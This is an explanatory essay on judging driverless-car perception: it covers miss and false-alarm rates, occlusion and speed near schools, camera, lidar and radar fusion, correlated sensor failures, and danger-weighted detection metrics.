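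Pixel counts measure only the detector's input. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes measuring detection performance directly. It multiplies a detection's confidence by its overlap with the true box, then finds the greatest distance at which this score stays above a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. An assessor can compare that distance with the vehicle's stopping distance. For example, a vehicle that reliably detects children up to 50 metres away in rain should not exceed about 40 mph on a wet road, and the safety margin would lower that limit further.

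### Why a 5% miss rate can mean almost anything

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of images, and the car gets ten images of a woman before it has to brake. Misses are rarely independent in practice, but if they were, the detector would miss her in all ten images about once in 10 trillion encounters (0.05¹⁰).

Now suppose that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in every image, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses the other 99 in 4% of images. The average per-image miss rate is still about 5%, so it doesn't distinguish this detector from the previous one, even though this one never detects the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100.

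*The missing link* shows how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions. It considers a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and collides with it only if the car's lidar-based detector misses it in at least 14 frames, or lidar scans. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. The paper treats the misses as independent and, allowing for sampling error, estimates that a dangerous run of them would occur in at most about 1 in 10,000 encounters.

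Nearly nine-tenths of that estimated risk comes from crowded scenes, although the detector's measured miss rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5%. The test data included only 67 crowded frames, so the risk estimate allowed for a true miss rate of up to 11%. More test data might therefore have reduced the estimated risk without any change to the detector. The paper also says that independence is a reasonable assumption only for typical cars.

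The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the average detection rate. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that failing to detect the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated motorway delayed emergency braking and often led to a collision, partly because the controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared.

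A useful requirement therefore limits how often the vehicle has no reliable track of a person by the time it must brake. Testers need to count this over many different people, because a thousand images of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to a thousand. *MTBF Model for AVs* suggests how strict the limit might need to be. In its model of motorway driving, severe misses have to be rarer than 1 in 10,000 to match human drivers' record on severe accidents. The model also shows why a requirement met at one speed may not be enough at a higher one. The chance of missing an object at a given distance stays the same, but misses at distances that were safe at the lower speed become dangerous.

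### What a false alarm costs

A developer can reduce misses by making the car brake on weaker evidence, but it will then brake unnecessarily more often. How weak the evidence should be depends on the severity of each kind of error. The severity values below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| | Somebody is there | Nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard | 0 | 1 |
| The car drives on | 1,000 | 0 |

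Suppose hitting a person counts as 1,000 units of harm and braking needlessly counts as 1. If the probability that someone is there is p, the expected harm is 1,000p from driving on and 1 − p from braking, so braking is better when p exceeds about 0.1%. With a lorry close behind on a motorway, a needless emergency stop might count as 50 units instead of 1, which raises the threshold to about 5%. These thresholds work only if the detector's confidence scores are calibrated.

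Such low thresholds are hard to use in practice because a system that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly braked on 1 in 10,000 of them, it would make three or four needless emergency stops an hour. Waiting until several images show the same hazard prevents many of these stops, but the vehicle travels further before it brakes. During Uber's one-second pause, the car travelled about 19 metres. After Uber removed the pause, it told the NTSB that false emergency braking had not increased, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

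Responding in stages is often better than waiting a long time for stronger evidence. The car can slow down gently on weak evidence, which does little harm if nobody is there, and brake hard once the evidence is stronger. By then it is already travelling more slowly and needs less distance to stop.

Drivers call needless braking phantom braking. In February 2022, after 354 complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation into phantom braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. In April 2024, the agency upgraded another investigation, into unexpected automatic emergency braking in nearly 3 million Hondas. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, since many drivers never report it and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard.

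### A child behind a parked car

A better detector cannot help while a child is completely hidden behind an SUV, but the car can control how fast it is going when she appears. With the same half-second delay and dry-road braking as before, a car can stop for a child who appears 20 metres ahead if it is travelling at 30 mph or less. At 10 metres the limit is about 20 mph, and at 5 metres about 12 mph.

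Some planners apply this reasoning automatically. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) plans for the road users it can detect but keeps full braking as a fallback in case a hidden one appears. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle behind the crest of a hill, it slowed down before the crest, while a version that considered only visible obstacles could not stop in time.

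*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule to demonstrate safe driving past an obstruction that may hide a pedestrian. The car slows gently to 4 m/s (about 9 mph) before it reaches the obstruction. It can then stop within 3 metres, given a half-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s².

Driving past every parked car at 9 mph would make city traffic very slow, so the software has to estimate where a child is likely to be hidden. It can use visible clues such as a school sign, a crossing guard or a queue of cars dropping off children.

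The Waymo collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 happened in such a place. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child, a nine-year-old who had just left a car in the queue, reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

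Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo's usual model for such comparisons, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), is an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This sets a high standard for reactions, because no real driver manages it all the time. The model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the modelled driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to another person's surprising action.

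But the model tests only the response to a surprise. Koopman (2026) objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that it leaves out the caution a driver should show before the child becomes visible. He considers a child stepping out between cars during school drop-off an ordinary event that a careful and competent driver would expect. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route.

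Based on Waymo's figures, a car that started at 16 mph instead of 17 would probably have stopped before reaching the child, given the same braking over the same distance. A human driver who would have hit her at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 would have had to start at about 13 mph to stop in time. This assumes a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and braking at 0.6 g, the values in Waymo's earlier illustration of human braking. Both estimates are rough and assume that the child would have come into view at the same distance.

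Waymo may well be right that its car reacted better than a human would have at the same speed, but that doesn't show whether 17 mph was slow enough. A fairer comparison would also include how fast careful drivers pass that queue on a school morning.

Both federal inquiries cover more than reaction time. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, to examine whether the car showed appropriate caution near the school and how it behaved after the impact. NTSB's account from March is preliminary, and the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 9 November 2026) mentions the January NHTSA investigation but reports no outcome. It also reports a separate new inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier recall fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses.

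NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, and requested video from the 30 seconds before contact. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which could show what the child was doing before emerging.

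## Choosing and combining cameras, radar and lidar

A vehicle that has to detect a child 50 metres away on a wet night needs at least one sensor that works at that distance in the dark and rain. Every type of sensor fails in some conditions, so most driverless vehicles carry several types. An assessor has to know what those conditions are and whether any one of them could make all the sensors fail together.

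### What each sensor measures and what defeats it

| Sensor | What it measures | Typical long range | Width of one pixel or beam at 100 m | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour | 250 m | 4 cm | Glare, darkness, fog, dirt or water on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance | 200–300 m | 35 cm | Fog, spray, smoke, dust, dark or mirror-like surfaces |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed | 250 m | 4 m | Clutter, indirect echoes, interference from other radars |
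| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | 100–200 m for a person | 14 cm | Surroundings about as warm as a person, dense fog |

The ranges are rough and vary between sensor models. The widths are based on the camera from the pedestrian study by Feifel and colleagues, lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart, a radar antenna 10 centimetres wide, and a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 50-degree view.

A camera gives the finest detail, and it is the only one of these sensors that can read the colour of a traffic light. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from differences between two cameras' images or between successive images, or from clues such as an object's apparent size. With two cameras 30 centimetres apart, a matching error of one pixel can make the estimated distance to a pedestrian wrong by about 1.2 metres at 30 metres, and by about 5 metres at 60. Low sun can wash out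 part of the image, and at night the camera depends on street lights and headlights.

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it. It measures distance by timing the echoes of light pulses. An echo from 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds, and a timing error of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by only 15 centimetres. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces among the things that weaken the signal. Droplets scatter the pulses, which hides distant objects and can produce false points in empty air. A black coat reflects little light. A polished surface can deflect the pulse so that no echo returns, or redirect it to another object, which then appears in the wrong place.

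Radar works in the dark, and its radio waves pass through fog and rain much better than light does. Future Transport News notes that dense fog can greatly reduce lidar's long-range performance, while radar may still track the vehicles ahead. Radar's main weakness is poor angular resolution. At 100 metres, the beam in the table is wider than a traffic lane, so a car on the hard shoulder and a car in the lane may merge into one echo.

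Bridges, signs and manhole covers also return echoes, and as the car drives towards them they approach at the car's own speed, just as a stopped lorry does. To avoid braking for every bridge, many driver assistance systems discount echoes from stationary objects, and they may discount the lorry too. They may also discount a pedestrian walking straight across the road, because radar measures only movement towards or away from it.

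Imaging radar uses many more antennas than conventional radar to produce a finer picture that includes height. Waymo (2021) described its own imaging radar as one of the first built for fully autonomous driving. AEEmobility's *Mobileye* reports that a model from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance systems, covers 170 degrees, makes half a million detections a second and has a dynamic range of 100 decibels. That dynamic range lets it register one echo ten billion times weaker than another, which helps when a pedestrian stands next to a lorry. Because it measures height, it can also separate a stationary car from the bridge above it.

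Oncoming headlights do not dazzle a thermal camera, but on a hot day a person may barely stand out from the road in its image. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths it uses, so the camera has to be mounted outside the windscreen, where it gets dirty. Like any single camera, it does not measure distance.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Sensor fusion can happen at three points between the raw data and the list of objects.

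In early fusion, the software combines raw measurements before it looks for objects. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods, describes projecting radar points onto the camera image. A weak radar echo and a faint shape in the same part of the image may together be enough to detect a person. This depends on knowing exactly how the sensors are positioned and angled relative to each other. If vibration or heat turns one sensor by half a degree, the projected points are off by about half a metre at a distance of 60 metres.

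In intermediate fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into learned features, and the software combines the features, usually on a grid that represents the ground from above. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this grid the workhorse of the field.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished lists of objects. The system still works when one sensor fails, but *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes that late fusion often performs worst. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) explains that this is because late fusion cannot use links between the sensors' raw data or features. If the camera and lidar detectors each score a woman just below the threshold, both drop her before the software compares their lists. Late fusion makes an investigator's work easier, though, because it leaves a separate object list for each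 sensor.

### When the sensors disagree

Suppose the camera detector reports a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and the lidar detector does not. The pedestrian may be a woman whose black coat returns too little laser light, or a life-size figure on a poster, which the lidar correctly measures as a flat panel. If the car follows the lidar detector whenever the two disagree, it ignores the poster but may hit the woman. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a person, it stops for the woman but also for the poster.

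In early and intermediate fusion, the network often learns during training how much weight to give each sensor instead of following a written rule. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested such networks by giving each object a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points. The fusion detectors' performance fell by about half, roughly as much as that of a detector that used only lidar, even though the objects were still visible in the camera images. With no lidar points at all, the fusion detectors found nothing, so in effect they had learned to treat objects without lidar points as absent.

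Those designs are older, and Possenti and colleagues cite newer ones built to withstand the loss of a sensor. An assessor can repeat the test on any system by deleting one sensor's data from recorded drives.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, studied which sensor should get more weight in which situation. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector found the object and the lidar detector missed it for 16.8% of the traffic cones, 13.7% of the pedestrians and 2.9% of the trucks. Small objects reflect few laser pulses, so a rule that always favours lidar is most likely to miss the smallest road users.

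The researchers then mapped how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car and added the map to four existing fusion detectors. The map raised average precision, a standard accuracy score, by at most 1.3 points, and the gain for the most adaptive detector was too small to distinguish from chance. For an assessor, the map's main advantage is that people can inspect it before the car drives, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

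Developers can also set an explicit rule for handling disagreement between sensors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system. Its normal driving channel uses all sensors together, while separate checks each use a single sensor channel. If two or more checks find that a safety limit has been violated, the car switches to a safe fallback path. This prevents one faulty sensor from triggering the fallback, but it also means that a real violation detected by only one sensor will not trigger it.

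### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla is the best-known company trying to automate driving with cameras alone. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller recounts how Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, defended this approach in April 2019. They argued that people drive by sight and that road builders designed signs, lights and markings for human eyes, so cameras capture the information that matters. Karpathy called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress.

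Cameras were also cheap. In 2019 Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo vehicle may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. Tesla could therefore fit cameras to every car it sold and learn from their driving. It had data from over a billion miles, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to rely on when they disagree.

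The woman and the poster show that such conflicts are a real problem. But removing the lidar would not help the software determine which of the two was in front of the car, and it would remove the evidence that something was in doubt.

The cost argument against lidar has weakened. According to Miller, an early automotive lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same manufacturer was selling units in volume for around $500. Waymo's driving data has grown about twentyfold since 2019.

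Miller, who used to work for another company owned by Waymo's parent, Alphabet, objects that people also use hearing and their sense of motion, and that cameras can't match human eyes in low light. He adds that human drivers, who are involved in about 1.19 million deaths a year worldwide, are a poor standard. The human example proves that sight can be enough for human-level driving when combined with a human brain, but not that today's cameras and software are enough.

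TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of Tesla's case. He considers cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers, but says the safety gains from "weak sensing" level off too early for anything beyond that. He gives the example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and covered a camera.

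Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents those miles as proof that driverless operation at scale needs cameras, radar and lidar. The miles are good evidence that the combination works, but not that cameras alone would have failed, because Waymo's cars also carried lidar and radar.

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours using several sensors, though each piece has limits:

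- On nuScenes, a public test of 3D object detection, the 67 best entries all used lidar and the best camera-only entry ranked 75th of 338, according to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025). The test rewards exact placement of objects, which is lidar's strength, and a car can often brake safely without it.
- Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had three crashes in about their first 7,000 miles, with safety monitors on board. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one per 800 miles to one per 11,000, and young software could explain it as well as missing sensors.
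- NHTSA (2026), which is investigating Tesla's supervised system after nine crashes in poor visibility, asked the company about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency linked it to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing, but did not describe what it says.

Miller also cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas drove into the sides of white trailers against a bright sky. These crashes are weaker evidence than they seem because both cars would have had radar, which Tesla removed from its cars only in 2021 and 2022. A trailer crossing the road has almost no speed of its own towards the car, so a radar filter that discards stationary objects may discard it too.

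Among the main fleets, Waymo and Motional (a robotaxi developer that uses Hyundai cars) combine cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's current hardware has eight external cameras. Miller reports that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, but NHTSA, in its letter, describes Tesla's system as vision-only since 2021 and asks what each sensor has contributed up to 2026. So it is unclear whether any Tesla now uses radar to drive.

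The strongest test of camera-only driving would compare performance with and without lidar and radar, using the same software on the same roads. A developer whose cars carry all three sensors could retrain its system without lidar and radar, replay recorded drives, and count how many more pedestrians it fails to track reliably when the car must brake. If a developer's cars have only cameras, an assessor can fit lidar to test vehicles to check the distances the software estimates from images.

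### Why a second sensor helps less than multiplication suggests

Suppose that a camera channel and a separate radar-lidar channel each miss a pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as slush covering the front of the car, makes both channels miss. These failures alone produce a joint miss in 1 encounter in a million, 100 times the rate from independent misses.

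Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 per channel, the formula gives these results:

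| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 |

Correlations near the bottom of the table are realistic for two networks that process the same kind of data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training images lowered it to about 0.58, while changing one network's architecture made almost no difference. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate. These are toy problems with error rates of about 10%, so the exact figures may not carry over to cars.

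Conventional software shows a similar pattern. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments with independently written programs, including a competition with thousands of entrants. Pairing two different programs made failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. With that improvement, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 encounters would fail together once in 100,000 to 1 million.

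The table uses counts from Cao and colleagues for a camera detector and a lidar detector. It compares how often both missed the same object with how often both would have missed it if their misses were independent within each distance band.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
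| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At every distance, joint misses were more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Under 10 metres, the correlation was about 0.16. This is well below the correlation between two networks with the same kind of input, which supports pairing different sensors instead of duplicating one. But it is still far too high to justify multiplying the two miss rates together. If the same correlation held for channels that each miss 1 encounter in 10,000, both would miss in about 1 in 60,000, whereas multiplication would predict 1 in 100 million.

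The miss rates don't show how often deployed cars miss objects, because the detectors are research models, some of the labelled objects are partly hidden, and a badly placed box counts as a miss. For a pedestrian whose labelled box is 60 centimetres deep, a distance error of a little over 30 centimetres is enough to count as a miss. Rare, dangerous misses may also be more or less correlated than common ones.

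Besides weather and dirt, a shared power supply or clock can make two sensors fail together. Two detectors trained on the same human labels may both miss a person lying on the road if the labels include no such example. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman in time, so a second set feeding the same prediction software would not have saved her. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

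### Mobileye's two separate channels

Mobileye's design keeps the camera channel separate from the radar and lidar channel. *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines both channels, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye says the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of the two channels' miss probabilities.

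*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if each channel in such a design fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. This assumes that the channels fail independently, and the result is about right if each failure lasts half an hour. Failures that last a second would coincide much less often, but a sensor that stays covered in mud all day would make a joint failure more likely.

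Mobileye also argues that separate channels need less test data. It estimates that validating a single fused system takes hundreds of millions of hours of data after every software update, whereas testing each channel separately takes only tens of thousands. Separate testing does need far less data if the channels are independent, but a tester has to show that they are. Showing with 95% confidence that one channel misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Showing directly that both channels miss the same encounter at most once in 100 million takes about 300 million. By Gottschalk and colleagues' method, showing that the correlation between the channels' misses is low enough to justify multiplying their miss rates takes about 270 million encounters, almost as many as testing both channels together.

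Separate channels have another advantage that does not depend on this arithmetic. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that if one channel fails, the car can continue on the other, while a car with low-level fusion has to stop. The fusion detectors that found nothing without lidar support this argument, although newer fusion designs may cope better.

The developer still has to decide how the car combines the two channels' reports. Their miss probabilities multiply only if the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, but then it also brakes for either channel's false detections. With three channels, the developer can require any two to agree before the car brakes. If each channel independently misses 1 encounter in 10,000, the car then misses about 3 in 100 million, and a false detection by one channel alone doesn't make it brake.

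The channels also cannot back each other up for every task. Radar and lidar cannot read a red light, so if the camera channel fails, the car must rely on its map or stop. Coverage may also vary by direction. An undated Mobileye fact sheet, which puts the cost of radar at a tenth of lidar's, proposes cameras and radar all around the car but only one lidar, facing forwards, so the radar-lidar channel would have only radar behind and beside the car.

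An assessor can ask Mobileye, or any other company that relies on separate channels, for every recorded case in which both channels missed the same object, and for the cause of each case. Even a few dozen such cases could reveal a shared weakness that the separate miss rates would not show.

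## Measuring perception errors by their danger

The detector scores developers usually publish give a missed parked car far down a side street the same weight as a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path, so an assessor needs other measures to tell which error is more dangerous.

### Precision, recall and the nuScenes score

Once a tester has matched a detector's boxes with the human labels, two simple shares describe the result:

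Precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported

Recall = real objects found / all real objects

Suppose a street scene contains five cars and five pedestrians. The detector reports ten boxes, of which nine match real objects and one is a false detection. Precision (P) and recall (R) are then both 90%, and so is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R).

All three figures change with the confidence threshold. Average precision does not depend on a single threshold, because it is computed by accepting the boxes one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose the detector reports five cars, the third of which is a ghost, and misses one real car.

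| Boxes accepted | Real cars found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

A common version of average precision assigns each level of recall the highest precision reached at that level or above. The four cars found contribute 100%, 100%, 80% and 80%, and the missed car contributes zero, so average precision for cars is 72%. If the detector finds all five pedestrians with no false detections, its average precision for pedestrians is 100%. The mean over the two classes, called mean average precision (mAP), is 86%.

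The best-known driving benchmark is *nuScenes* (2019), a collection of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore with ten classes of object. It matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres on the ground rather than by overlap, because a small position error can reduce the overlap for a pedestrian to zero. The benchmark averages the results for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes. A box 3 metres from a pedestrian therefore counts as correct at the 4-metre limit, even if the box is on the pavement and the pedestrian is in the lane.

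The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors, e, for the matched boxes:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))] / 10

The errors are in position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), speed (in metres per second) and attributes such as whether a car is parked. With an mAP of 0.86 and errors of 0.3, 0.25, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.79. Each error is capped at 1, so an average speed error of 10 metres per second lowers the score no more than an error of 1 metre per second.

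Now compare two detectors in the same scene, with the same five errors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Parked car, 70 m away | Woman in the car's lane, 20 m ahead |
| Ghost | A car on a distant verge | A pedestrian on a distant pavement |
| Precision and recall | 90% | 90% |
| mAP | 86% | 86% |
| NDS | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Separate results for each class would show that detector B is weaker on pedestrians, but not that the pedestrian it missed was about to be run over.

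### Comparing the planned paths

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed using a planner to decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to estimate where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. A tester runs this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

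PKL = Σ D(forecast from true objects ‖ forecast from detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the sum runs over the moments in the forecast. A perfect detector scores 0. Detector A would score close to 0 because the parked car does not affect the path. Detector B would score much worse because one of the planner's forecasts would have the vehicle stop for the woman and the other would have it drive on.

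In tests on nuScenes, PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. Philion and his co-authors also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two measures ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some participants' comments suggest that they had misunderstood the task, and their opinions are weaker evidence than collisions would be.

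A planner-based comparison can also reveal errors that don't affect the position of the boxes. In Tempe, Uber's system tracked the woman until the impact, so a score based only on box position would have been good. A tester could have exposed the problem by running Uber's prediction and planning software once with a steady "pedestrian" label and once with the labels it actually received, then comparing the two planned paths.

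But PKL also depends heavily on the scene. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied it to entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. At night, the mAP of one strong lidar detector fell from 0.65 to 0.39, yet its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25, probably because streets are emptier at night and errors change the planned path less often. An assessor who looked only at PKL might conclude that the detector works better at night.

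### Braking and steering needed to avoid a collision

A simpler way to rank errors is by time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a woman standing 20 metres ahead, it is 2 seconds. The measure assumes constant speeds. It also treats a false detection and a missed pedestrian alike if both are 2 seconds away, although the false detection may cause needless braking and the missed pedestrian may be killed.

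*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two kinds of error differently. Its method first checks whether the car and the object could collide within 5 seconds, given limits on how sharply each might accelerate, brake or swerve. If they could, the method calculates up to three quantities.

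For a ghost, the method estimates how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. In each image, the braking needed to avoid the ghost is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv × t)]

where R is the distance, Δv is the closing speed and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The method averages this braking and multiplies it by how long the ghost lasts. For example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second towards a stationary ghost 25 metres ahead needs to brake at about 1.4 m/s². If the demand stays the same for 2 seconds, the ghost costs the car 2.8 metres per second. Kaul and colleagues class anything from 2.5 upwards as critical.

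For a missed object, the method calculates the hardest braking needed at any moment while the object remains undetected. The same formula applies if the object moves at constant speed, and the full version also accounts for the object's acceleration. Braking of 4 m/s² or more counts as critical, and braking above 6 m/s² counts as imminent.

The third quantity is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. It depends on the sideways distance that the car must move, w, and on the time left after the reaction delay, T:

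a = 2w / T²

The table shows the results of these formulas for the woman whom detector B missed, assuming that she stands still, that the car keeps travelling at 10 metres per second, and that it must move 1.65 metres sideways to pass her with a margin of half a metre.

| Distance when finally detected | Time to collision | Braking needed | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 2.9 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
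| 15 m | 1.5 s | 4.2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 7.1 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |

If a vehicle fails to detect a person for one second, it has to make an emergency stop instead of braking moderately, and steering around the person becomes even harder. The method caps sideways acceleration at 5 m/s² because a vehicle might roll over beyond that.

Kaul and colleagues applied the method to three detectors, using recordings from two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds, so raw error counts greatly overstate the danger.

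The number of errors above the thresholds is much less certain, because it depends on the first step, the check for possible collisions. This check does not use lanes or maps, so it flags many vehicles on the other side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that seemed to require critical braking were outside the recording car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which assumes a single likely path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it may overlook real dangers, such as a car about to turn. An assessor can use the method to choose which recordings to watch first, as its developers recommend, but neither number is a reliable count of dangerous misses.

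The results also show that reducing one kind of error may not reduce the other. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, caused 92% less needless braking for ghost cars in nuScenes than the lidar-based AB3DMOT, but it had 919 critical misses to AB3DMOT's 696. All three detectors used the same confidence threshold of 0.1, which may have been stricter for BEVFusion than for the others, so better-chosen thresholds could remove part of the difference.

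### Scores for severity and box placement

The braking needed to avoid a missed object does not indicate how badly a collision would hurt somebody. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply the urgency of each case by its likely severity. They convert time to collision (TTC, in seconds) into a criticality score between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This gives about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. Severity comes from accident statistics and depends on collision speed and, for pedestrians, age. The most serious case then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second most serious counts 4 times as much, so that a very serious miss is still noticeable among many correct detections.

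In tests on 159 accident scenarios, the average F1 score was 0.974, while the average object safety score was 0.697 and the lowest was 0.019. In one scenario, the system failed to detect a car approaching from the left. As the two vehicles converged, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, but F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

These results show that the two scores can differ widely, but not how often they do with real detectors. The team used statistical models of sensors, partly to create dangerous misses on purpose. The weights of 16 and 4 are also a choice, and the study did not test whether they predict collisions. The distance within which a pedestrian automatically counts as fully critical needs checking before an assessor relies on the score. It is only about 5 or 6 metres, but a car travelling at 25 mph needs 15 metres to stop on a dry road.

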